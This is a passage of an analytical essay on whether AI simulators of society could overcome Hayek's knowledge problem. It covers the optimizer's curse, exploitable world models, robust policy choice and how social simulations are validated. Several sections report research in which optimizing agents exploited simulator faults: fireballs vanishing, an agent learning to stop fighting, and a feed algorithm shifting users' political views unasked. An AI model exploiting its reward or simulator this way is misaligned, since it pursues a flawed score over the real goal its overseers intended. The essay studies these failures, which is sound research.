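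Some local knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot put it into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a hypothetical bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan, but could not list all the cues that worried her. A model might learn to detect those cues from recordings, since self-driving cars can now drive, a skill that the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no theory could replace. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is a much narrower task than judging people, and that recordings contain only what somebody chose to record.

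Hayek argued that people create some knowledge by choosing and trading, and this is the hardest part of his argument for a simulator to overcome. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 after its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so before the launch there was no hidden demand for a planner to measure. Digital twins built from the survey answers would probably have rejected the Walkman too.

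The Walkman's success may still have been predictable. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach, so there was evidence in what they did, though not in what they said. An AI with records of behaviour might have found it too. Entrepreneurs are often wrong, so a simulator could be imperfect and still do better than they do. But it would have to suggest products nobody had imagined, and then predict how people would change after using them.

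Simulations of planning can easily leave this problem out. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning by one centre with planning by several, but its experiment involves allocating resources among known production methods and does not yet include a shared discovery problem. Success in such a test would show only that a planner could use knowledge it had already been given.

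### Whether AI removes Hayek's obstacle

The most detailed case that AI weakens Hayek's argument comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI can turn tacit local knowledge into data that people can copy and send, and that it can process far more data than any human manager. In their mathematical model, a headquarters and *N* local managers each decide how much effort to put into improving the business. Central ownership is sure to create more value if

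*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *K* is the number of branches that headquarters can handle, and *λ* is how much coordination multiplies the return on effort. *α* is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could get alone. In a chain of 100 cafés with an *α* of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by more than 2.4 if headquarters can handle only 50 cafés. If AI lets it handle all 100, a multiple just above 1.2 is enough.

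The formula assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. When the managers cannot pass it on, the model gives Hayek's answer, which here means that the managers should own the cafés.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples show that companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, software at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. But both companies bought supplies and hired workers at prices that depended on millions of other people's decisions. The examples are therefore good evidence that a centre can run a large firm inside a market, but weaker evidence that it could replace the market.

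Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also write that AI does worse in rare situations with little data and when people's preferences are very unusual. They expect these limits to shrink as AI improves, but add that local decisions may have an advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation. The founding of a new kind of society would be such a period.

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein (2024) is more sceptical. He thinks the dispute about AI planning is in important respects the old dispute about socialism. He argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the 2008 election, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become world famous. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data rather than to randomness. At a talk reported by Harvard Law School, he said that people's enthusiasm for Obama was not generally knowable because it was inside their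 heads. Such outcomes also depend on very many interactions between people.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein concedes that an AI with knowledge of "everything about everything" might predict even these outcomes, but he thinks collecting that much data is practically impossible. He also accepts that AI could give accurate probability ranges, which might narrow as it improves. Such ranges may be enough for designs such as unemployment insurance, which work without predictions of individual outcomes.

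Better data would therefore weaken Sunstein's objection, but no data about the present can include knowledge that people have not yet created. A simulation could produce that knowledge only if its simulated people invented, traded and changed their minds as real people would.

### Why there may be no shortcut

Even if a simulator could do this, it might have to go through every step. Some systems have a shortcut. For example, £100 at 3% annual interest will be worth 100 × 1.03⁵⁰, or about £438, after 50 years, so nobody needs to calculate each year in turn. In a computationally irreducible system, no method is quicker than running every step. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea, suggested that irreducibility is why scientists find complex systems so hard to understand.

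His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and a few produce patterns so complicated that nobody knows a faster way to find a later row than running every step. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) shows that defining this irreducibility is difficult, since a method might skip some steps and still be no faster. Proving that no shortcut exists is also very hard. rfarell therefore takes "no shortcut known" to mean only that nobody has found one so far. Nobody has shown that societies are irreducible.

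Irreducible systems can still be predictable in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks followed. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule, in which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Large regions of 1s will therefore shrink from the edges, which can be predicted without following the individual cells.

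The simpler rule predicts only some features of the system. Rule 110 is known to be irreducible, and one of its simplifications predicts little more than the absence of a certain five-cell pattern after the start. A planner might likewise find a simple rule that predicts the size of the population but none that predicts which party will be in power.

Irreducibility limits attempts to jump straight to the outcome, such as a world model trained to predict the statistics of 2050 directly from today's. A simulation that runs every step avoids this limit, and it may run much faster than the real society. At one simulated day per second, 20 years would take about two hours. To reach that speed, the simulator must leave out most of the detail, such as the movement of every atom, without losing anything that affects the answer. The planner would also need a separate run for each design. Trying a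 million designs for two hours each would take one computer about 230 years.

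## Searching a simulator for the best design

With a million computers, a planner could run those million designs in two hours. But a society described by only 40 yes-or-no choices has more than a trillion possible designs, and the same computers would need about 250 years to run them all. An AI would therefore have to test only some of them. It might score a few thousand designs, keep the best, make small changes to them, score the new versions and repeat.

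A design can get a high score because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. A search selects designs by score alone, so it favors overrated designs along with good ones. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a design is good when the design won a large search than when it was proposed on other grounds, even if the simulator is the same.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this problem its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, someone chooses between three options that are all worth zero. Each option's estimated value is right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of one unit. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 units on average but gains nothing.

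The disappointment grows with the number of options. Chen and Tyler (1999) give a good approximation for the average highest score among *n* worthless options:

highest score ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For 1,000 designs of equal worth, the winner looks about 3.2 units better than it is. For a million designs, the figure is nearly 5. Running each design more often would not help, because repeated runs average out chance events but not a mistake in the simulator's rules.

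Real designs differ in worth, which makes the search more useful. Suppose the true worth of the 1,000 designs varies as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of one unit each. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and the winner scores about 4.6 on average. About half of that is real. In general, if *τ* is the spread of true worth and *σ* the spread of the errors, the real share of the winner's score is

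*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

The winning design is therefore worth about 2.3 units. A design picked at random would be worth zero on average and the best of the 1,000 about 3.2, so even this poor simulator captures 70% of the possible gain. But if the upheaval of carrying out the design does 3 units of harm, a planner who believes the score expects a net gain of 1.6 units and instead gets a net loss of 0.7.

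The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the expected disappointment is 0.54 units when three options are one unit apart, but 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error that a consultant later noticed.

Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means moving each score towards the value expected before seeing it. In the example with 1,000 designs, the planner would halve every score. This corrects the forecast but leaves the same design in first place, since every score shrinks by the same proportion. The ranking can change when the simulator is less reliable about some designs than about others.

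Suppose a tax reform scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and a new constitution scores 6 with a typical error of 3. If the true worth of both kinds of design varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected scores are 1.6 for the tax reform and 0.6 for the constitution. But constitutions may vary far more in worth than tax reforms do. If their standard deviation is 3, the constitution's corrected score is 3 and it ranks first again. Nobody knows how widely the worth of untried constitutions varies, so two careful planners could make this correction and reach opposite conclusions.

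These calculations also assume that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one design in 10,000 triggers a fault in the simulator that adds 20 units to its score. A search of 1,000 designs has about a 10% chance of including such a design. A search of a million will include about a hundred, and one of them will have the highest score, so a more thorough search makes the chosen design worse.

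### Cheating in a learned world

Searches have found faults of this kind in learned world models. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained software to play a video game inside a learned copy of it. In the real game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained a model on them to predict what would happen next. They then searched for a player that survived as long as possible inside the model.

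In early experiments, the search found a player whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The same movements had no such effect in the real game. To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game more random, so that a trick that depended on one exact prediction would often fail.

| Randomness setting | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
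|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

With little randomness, the players were almost perfect in the learned game, but in the real game they scored slightly below the 210 of a player making random moves. At the lowest setting, the simulated monsters never fired, so there was nothing to learn. At a setting of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the player did well in both. With more randomness, the learned game was too hard for the players to learn much from it. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing the players in the real game, a test that a planner choosing a constitution could not run.

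That model was tiny by today's standards, and later ones have done much better. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. It practised only inside a world model, never in the game. So a search inside a model can find plans that work outside it, at least when the recordings and the final test come from the same game with the same rules.

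Even if the rules stay the same, a new strategy can lead to situations that the old players rarely reached. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained software to control a team of five heroes in a battle game, letting it practise only inside a learned model. In regular tests in the real game, the software won about 30 games in 60, but with more practice it fell to eight wins or fewer within four to six rounds of training. Nothing measured inside the model tracked the collapse. The model gave too much reward for safe activities, and the software was learning to stop fighting.

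The model had been accurate about its training games, but in games played by the new software it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there really were. Kieto solved much of the problem by retraining the model on the software's latest real games and keeping the software close to the version that had done best in real tests. The software then won 70.2% of 600 new games from one side of the map. (It won none from the other side, but its opponent also won none from that side when playing against itself.) The project used about 46,000 real games. A government correcting a society simulator this way would have to keep trying the simulator's designs in real countries.

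*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some faults of this kind are almost unavoidable. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of plans in the wrong order. If a planner can adjust plans by any amount, however small, every model that fails to reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, unless it rates all plans equally.

A wrong ranking does little harm when the two plans are nearly as good as each other. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a planner can look without risking a serious mistake. If the results of each period score between 0 and 1, this safe horizon is

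*H* = ½ × [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

Here *δ* is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next period, and *ε* is the largest ranking mistake the planner will tolerate. If the probabilities are off by at most one percentage point (*δ* = 0.01) and the planner tolerates a mistake as large as one period's maximum score (*ε* = 1), the safe horizon is 11 periods. A model 100 times as accurate would extend it to 101 periods. The formula covers the worst case, so a particular model may be safe for much longer, but the planner would need another reason to believe that.

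### Designs found in simulation and tried on people

A few researchers have searched a simulated economy for better rules and then tried the best ones on people. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) designed income taxes using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. Their simulated economy had four agents of differing skill, who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A simulated government set the tax rates for seven income brackets, changed them ten times in each run and shared out the revenue equally. The agents learned at the same time as the government, each trying to earn a lot for little work. The government's reward was total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

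In the simulation, these taxes scored 16% higher than the best alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Equality was 47% higher and total income 11% lower than in an economy without taxes. The agents found a way to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the learned taxes still scored higher than the alternatives. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later paper on the same system, reports that the system found the theoretically optimal tax policy in very simple economies.

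Zheng and colleagues then had American online workers play a version of the game for real money, in groups of four. They removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable, and cut the income thresholds to a third, because people produced less than the agents had. Measured by income multiplied by equality, the AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula and better than no taxes. They beat all the alternatives on another measure, which gave more weight to people with less money.

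The 16% advantage therefore did not appear with people, but the simulator may not be the reason. The human players faced fixed tax rates rather than the changing ones that had scored well, and those fixed rates had only been competitive with Saez's in the simulation too. People also often blocked one another's access to wood and stone, behaviour that the simulation had missed. Zheng and colleagues did not recommend the tax rates for any real economy.

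Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design* that the learned tax rates were above 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, and that few governments would consider such rates. They add that in other work the best rate ranges from about 20% to 80%, depending on how strongly the researchers assume that incomes respond to taxes. A search that uses only one such assumption will return a precise rate without showing how much that rate depends on the assumption.

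DeepMind's Democratic AI project based its simulated people on data from real ones. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a game in which four players repeatedly divide their coins between a private account and a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines each player's share. If the shares are equal, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of it (1.6 ÷ 4), so contributions tend to dwindle. In most versions, one player received 10 coins per round and the other three received fewer.

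Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed, and used the payouts under each rule to predict how people would vote. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes. The resulting rule rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, which helped poorer players, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

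New players tried this rule and a rival one, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against payouts in proportion to the coins contributed. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players based only on the share of their own coins they gave. In the most unequal games, where one player had 10 coins and the other three had 2 or 4 each, it won 47.4% against that rival, which is not reliably different from a tie. In a separate test, it won 62.4% of the votes against human referees who had practised sharing out the fund.

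The project also shows how much a search's result depends on its simulated people. Koster and colleagues designed a second rule using simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule based on imitations of real people. Park and colleagues' copies were also too rational in economic games, so a search that used them might produce a design with a similar flaw.

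Even good simulated players are modelled on people who lived under the old rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a new rule, but need people to live under the new rule to get a good model. One project they review started with a random rule, collected votes, trained simulated players, searched for a better rule and repeated the process with new people. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives that researchers had devised. Each round is quick when the trial is a short online game, but seven rounds of trying a new constitution could take a century.

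Newer projects search simulations populated by language models. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated users of X and the Chinese platform Weibo with agents fine-tuned on real posts. An algorithm chose which posts to show each user, experimenting at first and gradually favouring the choices that worked. On the subject of anti-abortion laws, the share of interactions between users with opposing views rose from 4% to 56%, and a measure of toxic language fell by about 30%. When the algorithm controlled how widely posts spread, a false message reached 24% of users instead of 40%.

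Huang and colleagues measured all of these gains inside the simulation, where the agents chose the same kind of action as the real user 66% of the time. The gains may therefore include some errors that the algorithm learned to exploit. There was also a change that the reward did not ask for. Average support for anti-abortion laws, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.01 under the original system and 0.38 under the new one. A platform that looked only at the reward could shift its users' politics without noticing. (Choosing the wrong reward is a separate problem from predicting the wrong outcome.)

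### Why cautious searches favour modest reforms

An AI can reduce the danger by subtracting a penalty from the score of any design that the simulator is unsure about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form:

adjusted score = score − *λu*,

where *u* measures the simulator's uncertainty and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise it. Developers often estimate *u* by training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree. In the experiments in *MOPO* (2020), penalties of this kind led to much better results than no penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the method to real robots.

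Such a penalty favours designs that resemble existing societies, because the models were trained on data about those and their predictions mostly agree. Suppose a tax reform scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1, and a new constitution scores 10 with an uncertainty of 6. After the penalty, the constitution scores higher if *λ* is 1 (4 against 2), but the tax reform scores higher if *λ* is 2 (1 against −2). The penalty can also be too small, because models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. In *MOPO*, penalties based on disagreement between models did worse than another kind when the task was unlike the training data, as a new society would be.

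Simulators built by different teams from different data and theories would be less likely to share mistakes. If four simulators have unrelated errors of equal size, averaging their scores halves the typical error. The winner among 1,000 equally good designs would then look 1.6 units too good instead of 3.2. But if any two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, using four reduces the 3.2 only to 2.6, and adding more could never bring it below 2.3. Some correlation is likely, since all the builders have the same human history to learn from. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge, for instance, made similar errors.

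A planner could also pick the winning design with one simulator and score it again with another. Kieto similarly chose software on one set of real games and reported its results on fresh ones. One version won 45% of the first set but only 34% of the fresh games. A second simulator would expose a radical design that had won because of a quirk in the first. It would expose fewer modest designs, because both simulators would have been fitted to societies much like the ones those designs would produce.

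Simulating a shorter period gives errors less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little sign of exploitation in a task where software swings a jointed pendulum upright. This is probably because the software predicts only a short way ahead and replans after every step. A government could similarly practise piecemeal social engineering with better forecasts by simulating the next two years, passing one reform, observing the results and simulating again.

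A planner with only one simulator can vary the simulator's assumptions, for example by running each tax system with simulated people who respond weakly, moderately and strongly to taxes. A design tuned to one of these assumptions will do badly under the others. Designs that do well under all of them tend to be adjustable, such as a tax rate that the legislature can revise every year.

A planner who has scores from several simulators or sets of assumptions still has to choose a design. For example, three simulators might give the following scores, where the present society scores zero.

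| Design | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax reform | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| New constitution, permanent | +12 | +6 | −9 | +3 | −9 |
| New constitution, easy to repeal after two years | +10 | +5 | −3 | +4 | −3 |

A planner who searched using only simulator A would choose the permanent constitution. A planner who wants the best worst case would choose the tax reform. This second approach resembles robust control, a method in engineering and economics for choosing policies that hold up under the worst plausible errors in a model. But the tax reform gives up 9 points if simulator A is right. A planner who wants to limit how far the choice could fall behind the best option would choose the constitution that is easy to repeal, which is never more than 4 points behind. Repeal limits the loss if simulator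 C is right, but only if it is a real possibility, and larger changes are harder to undo.

Caution of this kind does not always favour small changes, because a planner who penalises uncertainty has to apply the penalty to doing nothing too. The table gives the present society a score of zero in every simulator, as if its future were certain. But that society may change greatly on its own over 30 years, and the simulators might disagree about how. If one of them predicted a famine under current policies, leaving things alone could have the worst score in the table. MacAskill has a similar worry about relying on piecemeal reform when superintelligence arrives.

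Even a cautious search could find improvements that Popper's reformer would miss, such as combining reforms A and B from the earlier example, which do good together although each does harm alone. If both are small changes to familiar institutions, several simulators might all predict that the pair would work well. The government could then try the pair in one city, with a date set for ending the trial if the predictions turned out to be wrong.

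## Validating a simulator for a society that has never existed

Before a government tries even two small reforms in one city, it needs some reason to trust the simulator that recommended them. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what its builders intended, from validation, which checks the model's outputs against the real system it represents.

Suppose the builders want a 30% income tax, but a programmer types 0.03 instead of 0.30. Verification should catch this, for instance by simulating one household that earns £10,000 and checking that it pays £3,000. A program that collects the right tax may still mispredict how much the household will choose to work after the tax, and only evidence about real households can reveal that error.

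*The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that, for predictions of physical events, programmers can do verification with high confidence and validation is the main bottleneck. Some social simulations have failed even verification. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some published findings turned out to come from software bugs. Language models make verification harder, because no line of code sets out how an agent should respond to a tax.

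### Why a good fit is not proof

The best-known argument about the limits of validation comes from the earth sciences. In the early 1990s, American officials were using computer models to judge whether radioactive waste would stay put under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and scientists often described such models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected that nobody can prove such a model true. (They use "verify" to mean "prove true", which is stricter than the programmers' sense.)

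Their reason is that these models describe open systems, where factors outside the model can affect the outcome. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and work", and then goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The plan was honest, but it left out an exception, and nobody could have listed every exception in advance. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, nothing from outside can interfere.

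A failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which assumption. A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because a different model might have made the same one, or two errors might have cancelled out. For example, a simulator might predict that 1.2 million people will claim a benefit of £800 each, when in reality 1 million people claim £960 each. The total is £960 million in both cases, so the budget forecast is correct. If a reform then sets the benefit at £1,000 for every claimant, the simulator predicts a bill of £1.2 billion, but the real one is £1 billion.

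Modellers often check a model by tuning it on half of their data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually does badly on the test and the modellers then adjust it again, so the second half becomes tuning data too. They also cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a model's forecasts with what later happened. None of the forecasts was accurate. Such models typically fail because they misdescribe the system or because conditions change unexpectedly.

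Taken strictly, this argument applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, and people rightly rely on many theories that nobody can prove. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, reports that some ecologists called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that tests can only show a model to be wrong. Much of this disagreement disappears if support for a model comes in degrees. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that a model becomes more credible as it passes more tests, and more varied ones.

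Simulation researchers often judge a model by its operational validity, which means that its outputs are accurate enough for its purpose under the conditions in which people intend to use it. Engineers can check a traffic model against this standard by counting traffic in the city it represents. A simulator of a new society would have to be accurate under that society's conditions, where there are no observations to compare with its outputs.

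### Two models of the same tax

Suppose a country has tried income tax rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and a planner wants to fund a new society with a rate of 80%. Two models predict average taxable earnings at a tax rate *t*:

Model A: earnings = 50,000 − 25,000*t*

Model B: earnings = 50,000 − 25,000*t* − 250,000(*t* − 0.2)(*t* − 0.3)(*t* − 0.4)

In model A, people work a little less as the tax rises. Model B adds a term for people who emigrate or take undeclared work, and their number grows increasingly at higher rates. This term is zero at 20%, 30% and 40%, the rates the country has tried, so the two models agree exactly at those rates.

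| Tax rate | Earnings in model A | Earnings in model B | Tax per worker in model A | Tax per worker in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £45,000 | £45,000 | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| 30% | £42,500 | £42,500 | £12,750 | £12,750 |
| 40% | £40,000 | £40,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| 60% | £35,000 | £29,000 | £21,000 | £17,400 |
| 80% | £30,000 | £0 | £24,000 | £0 |

Model A predicts 50% more revenue at a tax rate of 80% than at 40%, while model B predicts no revenue at 80%. Their predictions differ by less than £100 at every rate from 20% to 40%. If the country also tried rates in between, such as 25%, a very large set of tax records might detect that difference and rule out model B. But no amount of data from that range could rule out a third model that matches model A exactly up to 60% and predicts that half the workers will emigrate above that rate.

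The planner could choose the simplest model, as scientists often do, but Oreskes and colleagues point out that little evidence suggests simple accounts are more likely to be true. Evidence about what people do under an 80% tax would settle the question, but somebody would have to impose that tax to get it, and that is the experiment the simulation was meant to replace.

This is a problem of extrapolation, or using a model for conditions outside those in which its builders fitted and tested it. Only one number changes in the example, whereas a design for a whole society changes hundreds of variables, and some, such as who owns the land, have no numerical scale along which to extend a trend.

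### How researchers check simulated societies

Most published simulations have been checked too lightly for this difficulty to arise. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact with one another. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, including 15 that used nothing else. Typically, people judged whether the agents seemed believable, as in the evaluation of Smallville, but in some studies a language model did. About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence. Most of them ran the simulation only once, although the same model can give different answers each time.

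Some of the objective comparisons measured the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how an algorithm changes behaviour on social media, it matters whom the agents follow and what they share, but researchers may check only whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Other studies check whether the agents reproduce a known pattern, such as echo chambers, which the language model has probably read about.

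Cost explains why some studies ran their simulation only once. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a small simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 to run on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, so 1,000 runs would have cost about $5,000. A government choosing a constitution could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a student. Their literature search ended in March 2025 and a single person classified the studies, so the counts are a rough guide to an early stage of the field.

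*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why one run of one version of a simulator is not enough. In the study, language-model agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Every agent was described as a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of the description changed, between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. This changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, but another leading model's by only one point.

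A researcher who had used only one layout could have published an effect of bullet points as a finding about human cooperation. Since the sensitivity differs so much between models, Ye and colleagues want researchers to measure it for each model and each claim. They would set the lowest standard for simulations used only to suggest hypotheses, a higher one for those used to explain why something happens, and the highest for those used to recommend a policy.

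Such an audit can show that a result is fragile, but one that passes may still be false. For example, a simulator that predicted full employment under every design would pass any robustness test. Builders therefore also need to compare a simulator's predictions with how real people behave.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then rely on it in a related one. A match in the first setting doesn't guarantee a match in the second, because the model may have a bias there that it lacked in the first. In another approach, researchers simulate first and use the results only to decide which studies to run with people.

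The third way, statistical calibration, uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one:

corrected average = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer).

Researchers can correct a simulator's bias by surveying real people, but a society that does not exist yet has no residents to survey. For an existing society, suppose 100,000 simulated citizens support a reform at an average of 62 out of 100. The researchers also survey 500 real people and find that the simulated versions of those people score 7 points too high on average, so they lower the estimate to 55. If the 500 are a random sample of the right population, this correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is.

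### When a match means little

A simulator can also match human results without having learned anything about people. In trials like Vivalt's, for instance, always predicting zero would often be close. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, worked out when this happens. In the kind of test they examine, a simulation passes if its effect is reliably within some margin *δ* of the human one. A constant prediction of zero passes whenever

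|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < *δ*,

where *b* is the measured human effect and *SE* is its standard error. Anyone can work this out before running a simulation.

They applied the rule to GPT-4's predictions from the *Nature* study of 70 survey experiments, using the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed 58 of the tests, while a simulator that always predicted zero would have passed 72. Zero also passed 42 of the 58 tests that GPT-4 passed, so those 42 are no evidence that GPT-4 had predicted how people respond. The other 16 are evidence that it had, because a simulator with the same amount of noise but no response to the treatments would have managed only one or two such passes. GPT-4's predictions did contain some information about people's responses, but the number of passes was a poor measure of it.

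Shao and colleagues then tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on an experiment with 4,003 Americans. Some of them learned that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. This changed their intentions to speak up about the subject by only 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. A prediction of zero would therefore pass at a margin of 0.10 (0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053), and Sonnet's prediction of 0.028 passed too. But the message changed people's beliefs about other Americans by 0.351 standard deviations, and Sonnet predicted a change of only 0.065. A planner who looked only at intentions would have called the simulation accurate and missed that it reproduced less than a fifth of the change in beliefs.

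The human data also limit how closely anyone can check a simulation. Shao and colleagues used an experiment on group discussion, with 70 groups in each condition, in which an AI facilitator led groups to bring up 2.9 more facts out of 30. The standard error was 0.81, so even a perfect independent simulation could not be shown to match the human result to within less than 1.33 facts (1.645 × 0.81). Far fewer than 70 comparable countries have had each kind of constitution.

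### Artificial societies with known rules

Nobody knows for certain what causes what in a real society, so researchers cannot check whether their explanations are right. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2017), announced a programme called Ground Truth that avoided this problem by using invented societies. Four teams programmed artificial worlds, which dealt with city life, financial governance, disaster response and conflict between states. Other teams, which could not see the code, studied these worlds as social scientists would, by requesting surveys, data and experiments. DARPA's *Ground Truth* gives the purpose as finding out how accurate the methods of social science are.

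The researchers faced three tests in each world. They had to explain which variables affected which, predict what would happen, and prescribe actions to achieve a goal. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the worlds as having "hidden causality", but the testers knew the answers and could run each prescription to see whether it worked.

On explanation, the two teams that took all the tests found at most 27% of the real causal links, and at most 43% of the links they proposed were real. Their share of acceptable answers ranged from 4% to 75% on prediction, depending on the team, the world and the round, and from 25% to 100% on prescription. The questions differed too much for a direct comparison, but a team could evidently sometimes steer a society whose rules it had mostly failed to identify. This is encouraging for planners who want modest improvements,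 but less so for utopian planners, because a steering method developed without knowing the real causes may stop working once the plan changes them.

More data did not clearly improve the teams' predictions, even though the organisers eventually gave them everything observable in the worlds. Another participating team reported in *Explaining and predicting human behavior and social dynamics* that existing methods for discovering causes had clear limitations on large, noisy datasets. All this work predates today's AI systems, which might do far better, but the artificial worlds were also much simpler than any real country.

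The builders of a society simulator could test how well their models extrapolate by using artificial worlds that they program themselves. They could fit a model to a world's history under taxes of 20% to 40%, then raise the tax to 80% and compare the result with the model's prediction. They could repeat the test as often as they liked, and success in many different worlds would be evidence for their method of building models. It would not validate their model of Britain, because people there might respond to an 80% tax in a way that none of the programmers had thought of.

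### Aircraft, history and registered forecasts

Engineers trust a new aircraft before its first flight largely because of simulations, and defenders of society simulators can argue that the same should apply to a constitution. The comparison holds when a design rearranges familiar parts. Air follows the same laws over a new wing as over an old one, and engineers can test the wing by itself. *Using simulations as test beds for social science research methods* compares the Ground Truth worlds to wind tunnels. Unlike a wind tunnel, which contains real air, an artificial society contains only the behaviour that somebody programmed.

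The social equivalent of testing a wing might be to pay volunteers a wage taxed at 80% for a month. But they would know that the experiment was about to end, and their employers and friends would still be living under the old taxes. Unlike air, citizens can also read the designers' plans and change their behavior in response.

The first flight of an aircraft is itself a trial. Test pilots start with gentle manoeuvres, compare the instrument readings with the simulation's predictions, and fly faster only if the two agree. The simulation justifies a short flight with a trained crew, but it doesn't justify carrying a full load of passengers.

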